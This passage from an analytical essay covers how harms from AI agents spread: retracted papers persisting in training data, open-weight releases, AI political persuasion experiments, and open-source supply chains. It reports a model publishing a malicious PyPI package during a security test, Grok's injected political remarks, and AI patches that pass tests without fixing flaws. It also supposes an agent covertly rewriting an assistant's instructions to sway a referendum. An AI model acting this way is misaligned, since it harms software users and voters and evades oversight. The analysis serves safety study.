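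An agent's mistake in an obscure technical note will get none of the attention that Wakefield's paper got, so the note's readers will probably behave like readers of the ordinary retracted papers in Hsiao and Schneider's sample.

### Errors in training data

Companies train language models on large collections of text, and a later correction does not change copies already downloaded. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched peS2o, a public dataset of scientific papers, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. The dataset contained about 12,200 of them, and nothing in it mentioned the retraction for 79 per cent of a checked sample. An AI model did the reading, and Gracia works for a company that develops measurement tools of this kind. Several of the study's quality checks failed, including the first check of this search,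 after which Gracia measured the accuracy of the matches on 150 new cases and adjusted the total.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models about 161 retracted papers that had received heavy public attention. Without web access, the models described between 82 and 88 per cent of the papers as not retracted. When they recognised a retraction, they usually gave wrong reasons for it. They rarely described a sound paper as retracted.

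A label can fix much of this if it reaches the model. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected wording of 59 passages of European Union law. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53 per cent of the time, close to chance. With a date and a note saying which text was the correction, they chose it 93 per cent of the time. So a publisher helps later AI systems more by attaching a machine-readable correction to every copy it controls than by silently deleting the page.

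### When the information is true

Publishing a correction doesn't help when the harmful information is true. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this problem in *Information Hazards* (2011), defining an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm itself or enables someone to cause it. One of his categories is the data hazard, which comes from specific content, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to build a bomb, even without the details. An attention hazard arises when somebody points out which of many known facts is the dangerous one.

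The last category is a particular risk with agents, because they can search large amounts of public material and publish a summary of what matters in it. Every fact in the summary may already be public, so a check for secrets would pass it, even though it saves an attacker months of searching. Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can backfire, because an adversary can infer from them that the idea is valuable. Deleting a post for safety reasons may therefore draw attention to the surviving copies.

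True information can also become dangerous years after it is published. In 2005 scientists published the complete genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. The equipment needed to build a virus from a sequence has since become cheaper and more common, so a reviewer in 2005 had to consider what future laboratories could do with it. The decision to publish was hard because the sequence also helps researchers understand and prepare for pandemics.

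### Releasing model weights

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model or train it further. A developer who has published them cannot withdraw them, repair other people's copies or see how people use them. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later a copy was circulating publicly, and removal requests did not stop it.

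Published model weights can have more effects than a published document because copies of the model can take actions. Agents like MJ Rathbun can run on openly released models, and Shambaugh pointed out that no company can shut such agents down, since the software is already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. A released model also retains the errors it had at release. All three of Thelwall's models have public weights, and a copy without web access will never be updated by a later retraction.

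When OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing model, in February 2019, it released only the smallest of four versions, citing the risk of misuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had already published their own replica of the full model in August.

OpenAI staged the release by the strength of the model, whereas a canary release is staged by the number of users. Every version went to everyone and stayed public. The nine months of observation covered only the weaker models, so the decision to release the strongest still depended on a prediction of how people would use it. The delay did give outside researchers time to study the risks and build tools for detecting machine-written text.

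OpenAI released its next open language models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025, and this time the company first tried to make them harmful itself. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, which OpenAI offered only as a service, and added little to what other open models could already do. Such a test replaces months of waiting with an experiment before release, but it covers only the training methods known at the time, and the weights remain available to people who later find better ones.

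Developers can also remove dangerous information from a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues did this with texts on biological threats, and the resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts. But the models could still use the information when someone supplied it in a prompt, so the method works better for a model on its own than for one that can search the web.

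### What withholding costs

Withholding information can also cause widespread, delayed harm. In 1980 British researchers tested lorcainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, on fewer than a hundred heart-attack patients. Nine patients on the drug died, compared with one on the placebo. The researchers attributed the difference to chance, the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results stayed unpublished until 1993. Meanwhile, doctors widely prescribed similar drugs until a large trial at the end of the 1980s showed that some of them increased deaths. The lorcainide team later wrote that their results might have given an early warning. Monitoring the people who received the results would not have revealed this harm, because it fell on people who never received them.

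Openness also helps people find errors. Gracia could search peS2o for retracted papers only because the dataset is public, and nobody outside a company can run the same check on a private one. Anyone who doubts Thelwall's result can test the same models, which will remain available unchanged. Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's 59 hours from its public activity and asked GitHub, which hosted its code, to keep the account as a record. Open weights also let hospitals run a model without sending patient data to a company, and let researchers examine how it works without a developer's permission. Restrictions may mainly affect users like these, since a capable attacker can sometimes rebuild what a developer withholds, just as the two students rebuilt GPT-2.

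The usual argument for caution is that publication cannot be undone, while a withheld document can still be published later. But the harm from withholding it can also be permanent, as late publication did not help patients who had already taken the wrong drug. It seems reasonable to publish by default and to withhold mainly when the content gives readers a usable means of causing serious harm and the people at risk need time to protect themselves.

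### Disclosure with a deadline

Software security has an arrangement for that last case called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a security fault reports it privately to the people who can repair it. Both sides keep it secret for a fixed period, the embargo, while the recipient prepares a repair. When the embargo ends, the finder may publish even if no repair exists.

Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, gives the recipient of a private report 90 days to repair the fault. If the recipient does so in that time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the new version. If attackers are already exploiting the fault, the recipient has seven days instead of 90. Project Zero sets a deadline because companies once left private reports unanswered for months or years. The deadline appears to work. By Project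 Zero's count in 2019, recipients had repaired more than 95 per cent of reported faults in time.

Like a canary release, the embargo limits exposure at first. But its purpose is to remove the cause of harm before the information spreads, so it doesn't depend on anyone observing harm during the trial. It requires a recipient who can repair something, and nobody can do that for the sequence of a virus or a set of model weights. An attacker may also find the same fault independently during the embargo. Agents may report faults faster than people can repair them, since a volunteer who receives two hundred valid reports in a week cannot fix all the faults in 90 days.

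Journalists can catch errors by asking the subject of a story for comment before it runs. Ars Technica had not contacted Shambaugh, who would have recognised the false quotations at once. An operator could require an agent to send a draft to any named person it writes about and wait a fixed number of days before publishing. The person would then see any errors before the draft reached anyone else.

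## Persuading people at scale

The subject of a false article can find it and ask the publisher for a correction. When an agent changes someone's mind in a private conversation, nobody else sees the text, and the person may never suspect that anything is wrong. An agent can reach many people this way by starting the conversations itself, or by rewriting the instructions of an assistant that already has millions of users. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes how the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments in May 2025. That change was easy to notice, but a subtler one might go unnoticed for months.

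The harm depends on how much one conversation changes a person's mind, how long the change lasts, and what happens when millions of people have such conversations. Researchers have measured the effect of a single conversation many times and have tracked it for up to ten months, but they have hardly measured the effect on a whole population.

### The effect of one conversation

Some of the best-known early evidence concerned conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence. Belief fell by about 20 per cent. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that in one of the experiments it fell by 19.4 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent among people who chatted with the model about something else. Later experiments found similar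 effects. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when the theories were still new.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues, using 76,977 responses from British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a policy out of 100 before and after a conversation with a model, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive of the standard models, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved participants 11.8 points further than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

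Instructing a model to fill its argument with facts worked better than storytelling or moral appeals. It raised the average effect from 8.3 points, under a plain instruction to be persuasive, to 10.6. But only 62 per cent of GPT-4o's claims were accurate under the fact-heavy instruction, compared with 78 per cent under the others. The false claims seem to be a by-product, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. A fact-checking gate would therefore remove errors but leave much of the persuasion in place, including accurate but one-sided claims.

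Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before three national elections. They randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him (Waldron, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, 2026). The shift was about ten points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. Few of the Americans changed how they planned to vote, though they felt warmer towards the other candidate (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

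Campaigns already have other ways to persuade people, so the comparison with advertisements matters. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 people in which chatbots did about as well as persuasive videos, including real campaign advertisements. Newer models did better than video in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), where chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points and a video raised it by 13.5. That paper also casts some doubt on the importance of facts, because the fact-heavy instruction gave no overall gain and made one model, GPT-4.1, clearly less persuasive.

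AI is now also more persuasive than skilled people, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

All these figures concern opinions, which are a poor guide to actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. Conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. Opinions changed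 mainly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An operator who measured only opinions during a trial could miss a campaign that was very good at getting sympathisers to act.

### How long the effect lasts

Six follow-ups give a rough picture.

| Subject | Source | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
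| Social media | Velez and colleagues | 3 weeks | 60% |
| British policy issues | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | 36–42% |
| US presidential candidates | Lin and colleagues | 1 month | About a third |
| US immigration policy | Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Conspiracy theories | Costello and colleagues | 2 months | Had not worn off |
| British policy issues | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5–10 months | 14% |

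The figure for Lin and colleagues comes from Vargiu and Nai (2025), *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. In the longest follow-up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Except for the conspiracy theories, the effects tend to fade fairly quickly, though a small remainder can last most of a year.

Persuasion is less worrying than publication because its effects fade without anyone having to reverse them, but people act on opinions while they hold them. In the same work by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, the persuasion had no detectable effect on a new decision to give, but the charity still had the first donations. Similarly, someone who changes their mind for a fortnight can help elect a government for four or five years.

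### Scarce attention

Most of these experiments paid people to talk about politics with a chatbot. Outside experiments, an agent first has to get people to listen, and the best evidence so far suggests this is hard.

Velez and colleagues built an assistant and had 3,160 registered voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly switched some participants to a version that argued against the participants' views on universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Everyone else kept the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

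Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. When opinions were expressed as a yes-or-no vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, the hidden version shifted 1 per cent of people and the open conversation shifted 21 per cent. The margin of error on the 1 per cent ran from −1.6 to 3.7, so the hidden version may well have had no effect.

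The assistant rarely had an opening to raise basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the participants never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. People seldom talk to assistants about politics. In the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for advice on how to vote. Participants who did hear the arguments changed their views little, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a long discussion. They also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

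The experiment may overstate or understate how much an assistant could persuade people. The researchers chose a subject on which few people have firm views and paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, so ordinary use might have even less effect. But they also told the assistant to be restrained, and a company could train a model to persuade rather than just instruct it to.

Few people respond to advertisements inviting them to talk to a political chatbot. Chen and colleagues offered people on Meta's platforms a dollar to do so, and of the 8,253 who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages. They estimated that the chatbot cost $48 to $74 per vote gained, depending on how they recruited people, compared with about $100 for conventional advertising. However, they doubted that the method could scale far.

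The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach usually decides a message's total effect, because some content reaches hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but hardly any is hundreds of times as persuasive. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising affects vote choice by less than one percentage point.

Sceptics can also argue that rival campaigns will use the same models and cancel each other out. This is plausible when both sides send messages to the same voters, but less so when one side controls the assistant, because the other cannot join the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that even if every campaign had equal access to persuasive AI, the companies that supply it could still decide which positions their models will argue for.

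### A small shift in a close vote

Suppose a country with ten million voters will hold a referendum on basic income, and four million of them use the same assistant. In spring, an agent that maintains the assistant rewrites its instructions, and the assistant then favours a basic income whenever the subject arises. If this raises support among its users by one percentage point, the uncertain figure from the field experiment, 40,000 votes change from No to Yes.

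Without the change, Yes would have lost by 4.97 million votes to 5.03 million. With it, Yes wins by 5.01 million to 4.99 million.

An advertising campaign for a much more persuasive chatbot would gain fewer votes. If all ten million voters saw the advertisement and responded at the rate Chen and colleagues observed, about 88,000 would talk to the chatbot. If one conversation in twenty produced a lasting vote, as those researchers assumed, the campaign would gain about 4,400 votes. The assistant's faint bias gains nine times as many because the assistant doesn't have to recruit users.

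Nationally, support has risen by 0.4 points. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes given earlier, detecting that rise would take two polls of about 250,000 people each, while an ordinary poll surveys about a thousand. Even polls of 250,000 would not show what caused the rise, because news, prices and the campaign also move opinion between spring and autumn.

The company that runs the assistant could measure this better by keeping half of its users on the old instructions as a control group. Surveying about 40,000 people in each half would be enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. But a person persuaded by the assistant may repeat its arguments to a friend in the control group, and to people who never use the assistant.

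Suppose two million users get the new instructions, which raise their support by one point directly, and their conversations then raise everyone's support by another half point. Support rises by 1.5 points in the treated group and by 0.5 in the control group. The trial shows a difference of one point, which suggests 20,000 extra votes. The real gain is 70,000, of which 40,000 come from people who never had the new instructions.

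Friends might also argue back. If the talk lowers everybody's support by half a point, the treated group gains 0.5 points and everyone else loses 0.5. The trial again shows a difference of one point, but Yes loses 30,000 votes overall. The same result is therefore compatible with a large gain and with a loss. The half-point is invented, since none of the experiments described above measured how AI persuasion spreads from person to person. Most of their participants were strangers who answered an online survey alone, which helps keep the groups from influencing each other but doesn't measure what participants later told their friends.

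The referendum result doesn't settle the question either, because a majority of 20,000 has many possible explanations and nobody can rerun the vote without the assistant.

### Slow effects that no single message reveals

In the cases above, the agent argues for something. An agent might also cause harm without arguing for anything, or through many messages that would each look harmless to a reviewer. There is much less evidence for these harms.

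The field experiment on basic income gives some evidence that persuasion by AI assistants does not build up with repetition, though it covered only one issue over eight weeks. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion heard more than twice as many persuasive remarks as the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no further. People commonly assume that persuasion does build up. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers and commentators have generally accepted this about partisan media, along with the idea that the effect of a single exposure soon fades.

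*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) cites research on some short-term effects of agreeable assistants, which left people surer that they were right and less willing to settle conflicts with others. It also cites an analysis of conversations with people who had suffered bad outcomes, in which chatbots flattered or agreed excessively in more than 70 per cent of messages. That sample cannot show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected people who had come to harm. The paper also argues that months of conversations with such assistants may reshape what people feel and want, in ways they then experience as their own. This conjecture is hard to test, because the people affected might report that they were content.

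Another conjecture is that opinions will become more alike if most people put their questions to the same few models. An operator could easily overlook this. Suppose half of a population rates a policy at 20 out of 100 and the other half at 80, and a year later everyone rates it at 50. The disagreement has disappeared, but a trial that compares averages would show no effect because the average is still 50. This would be a large change, though whether it would be harmful is debatable.

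One operator can run a group of coordinated AI personas that appear to be separate people. The group might persuade by making a view look popular, even if no single account says anything false or especially convincing, and a reviewer who checked each account separately would miss that effect. *Artificial Influence (2023)* suggested that AI able to persuade millions of people directly could change mass opinion quickly, because an idea would no longer have to pass from person to person. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. But their experiments, like the others here, paired one participant with one persuader, so the effect of fifty coordinated personas on one forum is still a guess.

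### Limits on reach, disclosure and logging

A limit on reach works even if nobody can measure the harm. If the company in the referendum example had restricted the new instructions to 1 per cent of its users until after the vote, the direct effect would have been 400 votes instead of 40,000. An operator can also cap the number of people an agent may contact about a political subject, counting contacts from all the accounts it runs towards one total. Limiting reach also delays useful changes, including a correction to an assistant that was already biased.

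Slowing the agent down helps somewhat. When Hackenburg and colleagues made their AI write messages of about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before each reply, as the debaters did, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. It still moved people by nearly ten points, though, and unlike a debater it can hold thousands of conversations at once.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to do little to protect them from persuasion. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot introduced itself to some participants as an AI and to others as a human, and it was equally persuasive in both cases. Nature Asia notes that participants in the election experiments even knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Disclosing which side the chatbot favors may work better. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*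 reports that people resist a chatbot more when they think it is politically biased. A label also lets people end the conversation, an effect that is missed when only those who stay are measured.

Logs and audits look like the most promising safeguards for an assistant with many users, because hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in the text. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors put the same questions to a chatbot repeatedly and watch for answers that become more political. Their own method could also be used to check an assistant before release. They replayed participants' earlier conversations under the new instructions and counted how often the assistant would have raised basic income. A reviewer could do that in an afternoon, without waiting for anyone's opinion to change. If the test showed that the assistant had begun to take sides, that would be reason enough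 to stop the release, even though the test could not predict how many votes would be affected.

An agent that chooses whom to contact is harder for outsiders to audit, because they cannot see its private messages and it may never write to them. The operator would have to keep the messages, the instructions behind them and a list of the accounts that sent them. This log would let someone find the recipients later and tell them who had written to them and why. It would also record many people's political opinions, so the operator would have to restrict access and delete it after a fixed period.

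## Changes to shared open-source software

The users of an open-source library are usually harder to trace than the people a persuasive agent wrote to. The agent's operator can keep a list of recipients, but anyone may download a library's code and build it into other software without telling anybody. Download counts don't help much, because one download may be a test copy deleted a minute later and another may end up in a million phones.

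### How a new version travels

A maintainer, or an agent acting for one, uploads a new version of a library to a registry, and other developers' package managers (the programs that fetch libraries) download it from there. Many developers specify a range of versions, such as 2.4 or any later version that begins with 2, and the package manager normally installs the newest one in that range. The new version also reaches projects whose developers never chose the library, because some other package they use depends on it. Companies then build all these packages into products that they ship to customers.

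From then on, the copy inside the product has no connection to the registry, so it keeps running after a maintainer withdraws the version, as the date library's volunteer did in October. Withdrawal may not stop new installations either. On the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry for Python, a maintainer can "yank" a bad release. Installers then skip it unless a project requests exactly that version, an exception meant to keep the withdrawal from breaking products that rely on it.

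A fix has to pass through the same chain of packages as the fault did, and it often spreads more slowly. A single maintainer who has abandoned a package, or who requires one exact version of the library, can delay the fix for everyone whose software depends on that package. Suppose a product depends on the library through a chain of five other packages, and each of their maintainers has a 90 per cent chance of passing on a fix within a month of receiving it. The chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, and even then the fix may take five months to arrive.

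*2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), which covers projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, reports that developers typically took 4.4 weeks to release a fix after a security flaw was disclosed. Another ten weeks typically passed before users received an alert. Projects that applied the fix then took about a week, but many never applied it. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) reports a similar median of 34 days to create a patch. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,396 reports about Python packages, in which maintainers fixed 41 per cent of the flaws only after public disclosure, with a median delay of two months.

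Release dates also understate how long people remain at risk. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) points out that attackers can use a flaw on each machine until its owner installs the patch, and that many owners keep old versions even after a well-publicised breach. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) found almost no relation between the severity of a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and the time taken to fix it. The age of the kernel version mattered more, and flaws in older versions stayed unresolved for longer.

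### A malicious package that lasted an hour

Some faults are caught before they spread widely. During a security test in 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it. In September, Anthropic added that it believed all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages to examine them.

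Anthropic learned of the incident much later than PyPI did. The company began a review of old test records on 23 July and found the incident the next day. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026), Anthropic has not said when the package was uploaded. The earliest of the three incidents in that review dates from April, so the delay was less than four months. The defence worked quickly because it did not depend on the agent's operator noticing anything.

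Speed like this is possible when a program does something a scanner can recognise as hostile. A scanner for malicious code would not flag an honest mistake, such as the date library's handling of a repeated hour.

### Faults that lasted for years

Log4j is a library that Java programs use to record events in a log. In 2013 its developers added a feature that let logged text trigger a request to another server. An attacker who could get the right text into a log, for instance by typing it into a search box, could make the program fetch and run the attacker's code. Nobody publicly reported this flaw, known as Log4Shell, until December 2021. Like the dormant code behind Google Cloud's outage, the feature had done no visible harm until a particular input arrived.

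By then Log4j was in a huge range of products. Researchers at Google counted more than 17,000 packages that relied on the affected part, about 4 per cent of the main Java registry. The maintainers released a fix within days of the disclosure, found it incomplete, and released three more before the end of the month. In July 2022 the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

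Someone using the name Jia Tan deliberately put a backdoor in xz, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. This person began contributing useful work to xz in 2021, gradually gained the trust of its overworked maintainer, and received the right to publish releases. In February 2024 they published a version with the backdoor, a hidden way into other people's servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it by chance in late March while investigating why remote logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should.

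The maintainer relied on contributors to earn trust through good work, and Jia Tan did that work for more than two years. Such an attack takes a person years of effort, but an AI agent could keep up many such accounts at once, so the effort may not deter attackers for much longer.

Software flaws commonly go unfixed for years, as Log4Shell did for eight. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) examined 5,914 catalogued flaws in 11 large open-source projects and estimated the time from the change that introduced each flaw to the change that fixed it. The average was 1,501 days, or about four years. Project averages ranged from roughly two years in Chromium, the basis of the Chrome browser, to seven in the encryption library OpenSSL.

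The lifetimes closely follow an exponential distribution, in which the share of flaws still unfixed after t days is

S(t) = e^(−t/1501)

By this formula, developers fix half the flaws within 1,041 days, and about one in seven remains unfixed for at least as long as Log4Shell did. The comparison is rough because the 11 projects are written mainly in C and C++, while Log4j is written in Java. The real lifetimes are probably longer, since the sample includes only flaws that people have found.

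Because an exponential distribution is memoryless, a flaw that has already survived for three years has the same expected time left as a new one, about four years. The absence of complaints about a release is therefore weak evidence that any remaining flaw will surface soon. The curve fits well up to about 5,000 days, after which the age of the projects limits how old a flaw can be.

Ordinary bugs, most of which don't affect security, are often found sooner. Pebblebed, a venture fund, published an analysis of 9,876 bugs in the Linux kernel. Half lasted no more than a year, but the average was 2.8 years and the longest lasted 20.7 years.

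### Pinning, quarantine and reproducible builds

A developer can pin a library, which means naming one exact version and usually recording a digital fingerprint of its files. The product then keeps using that version until the developer changes the pin. Pinning would have protected a billing company that was still using the date library's March version, but it also preserves old faults. A company that pinned Log4j in 2015 still had the Log4Shell flaw in 2021 and had to change the pin to get the fix.

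Registries can quarantine a package. On PyPI, for example, administrators can block new installations of a suspicious project while they examine it, and lift the block if the alarm was false. This is much better than having to choose at once between deleting a package and leaving it up, and a mistaken quarantine does little harm. However, someone must first suspect the package, and quarantine does not affect copies already installed.

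Reproducible builds let anyone check for tampering in the build process, which turns the source code that programmers write into the files that computers run. Repeating a reproducible build produces exactly the same files, so a difference shows that somebody has tampered with the build. The method doesn't assess the quality of the source, so the date library and Log4j would both have passed, because their published source contained the fault.

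The backdoored xz release archive contained a build script that was missing from the project's public code repository. Rebuilding from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor, but comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script. Someone would still have had to ask why it was there, because release archives often contain a few generated files.

### Waiting before installing

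Developers can also set a minimum age for new releases, so that the package manager ignores any version published within, for example, the last seven days. If other people discover a fault during that week, the registry removes the release and the developers who waited never receive it. The delay does not protect them from faults that take longer to discover.

| Fault | Time from release to discovery | Part of that time a seven-day wait avoids |
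|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 package | At most about an hour | All of it |
| xz backdoor | 34 days | 21% |
| Date library (hypothetical) | About 6 months | 4% |
| Log4Shell | About 8 years | 0.2% |

Waiting longer helps little with flaws like those that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied. By their formula, developers fix 0.5 per cent of flaws within seven days of introducing them, 2 per cent within thirty days and 22 per cent within a year. These figures overstate how much waiting helps, because they count from the change to the source code, which may come weeks before the release.

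A waiting period also works only if other people install the release sooner. Suppose 100,000 firms use a library, and each installed copy has a 1 in 50,000 chance per day of revealing a particular fault. If every firm installs the release at once, two firms a day notice the fault on average, and discovery within a week is practically certain. If 95,000 firms wait a week, the remaining 5,000 have only a 50 per cent chance of finding the fault before the others install it. If all of them wait, nobody finds the fault that week, and all 100,000 firms still install it on the same day, only a week later.

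Waiting to install a package makes a fault harder to catch if the fault appears only in real use, because some users then have to install the package before anyone can find it. But scanners can examine a package that no ordinary user has installed. If Anthropic is right about the 15 systems, only security companies ran the Mythos 5 package, so everyone else could have waited without making it harder to catch.

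Linux distributions already release new software in stages. Developers and enthusiasts run test editions that receive it within days, while most companies run stable editions that receive it months later. Freund found the xz backdoor on a test edition, before it had reached most of the stable ones. A thirty-day wait would have let the first backdoored version through four days before he reported it.

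Waiting also delays security fixes, because package managers fetch them the same way as other updates. Attackers were exploiting Log4Shell on a large scale within days of its disclosure, so a firm that waited a week for the first fix would have stayed exposed when the danger was greatest. Exempting all security fixes would let a publisher skip the wait by labelling a careless or malicious release as a fix, and even an honest fix can be wrong, as Log4j's was. It seems sensible to let a person grant the exemption for each urgent fix and to keep the wait for everything else.

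### Finding faults faster than people can fix them

Unlike these defences, searching for defects before they cause trouble shortens the time they stay latent, and AI models have become very good at it. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find security flaws in important software with its Claude models. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results for open-source software on a dashboard. By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 per cent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, and the maintainers had released fixes for 629.

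VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, found fewer fixes using Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the flaws Anthropic has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 entries marked as fixed, only 15 more than in September. VulnCheck counted another 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

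Cornelißen (2026) reconciled the two figures in *Glasswing*. Maintainers have released fixes for 629 of the reported flaws, but only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The higher figure is therefore the better measure of repairs, but it is only 12 per cent of the flaws reported. Anthropic also acknowledges that many people may not have installed a fix that has been released.

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of fixes for 97, according to figures from the dashboard quoted in a message on the security site Openwall (2026). Over the next 164 days, the number of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and the number of fixes by about three, so the backlog of unfixed flaws grew from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. At that rate of fixes, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

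Some of those reports will never lead to a fix because they are wrong or trivial. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies human checking as the bottleneck, and the company now sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that were public by early November, he had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor, while nine still awaited assessment. Maintainers have also read more reports than the dashboard shows. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company stopped counting many reported findings in November because they duplicated others.

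The backlog has not yet led to many known attacks. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. But those flaws are already public, so the figure is weak evidence about the thousands of others. Publishing a fix also carries some risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw and then look for machines that still run the old version.

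A maintainer with two hundred reports will be tempted to have an agent write the fixes. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested how well OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 could patch six serious and complicated flaws in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models rarely succeeded. Some patches blocked only a few of the ways to exploit the flaw, and others passed the tests without removing the cause.

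The test is small and harsh, with six hard flaws and some deliberately poor instructions. The researchers work for 1Password, a security company, and stronger models have appeared since they began in May 2026. The patches that satisfied the tests are still a concern because they are the kind a busy maintainer approves. Approving one marks the flaw as fixed, so people stop looking for it, and the patch spreads faster than an ordinary release because users hurry to install security fixes.

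### Dependence on open-weight models

Companies increasingly build downloaded AI models into their products, as they do with software libraries. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees warned that American firms were coming to depend on Chinese models with published weights. In their report (House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2026), they compare these models with network equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to pay to remove it. The chairmen expect that removing the models after companies have embedded them widely would also take years and cost billions of dollars.

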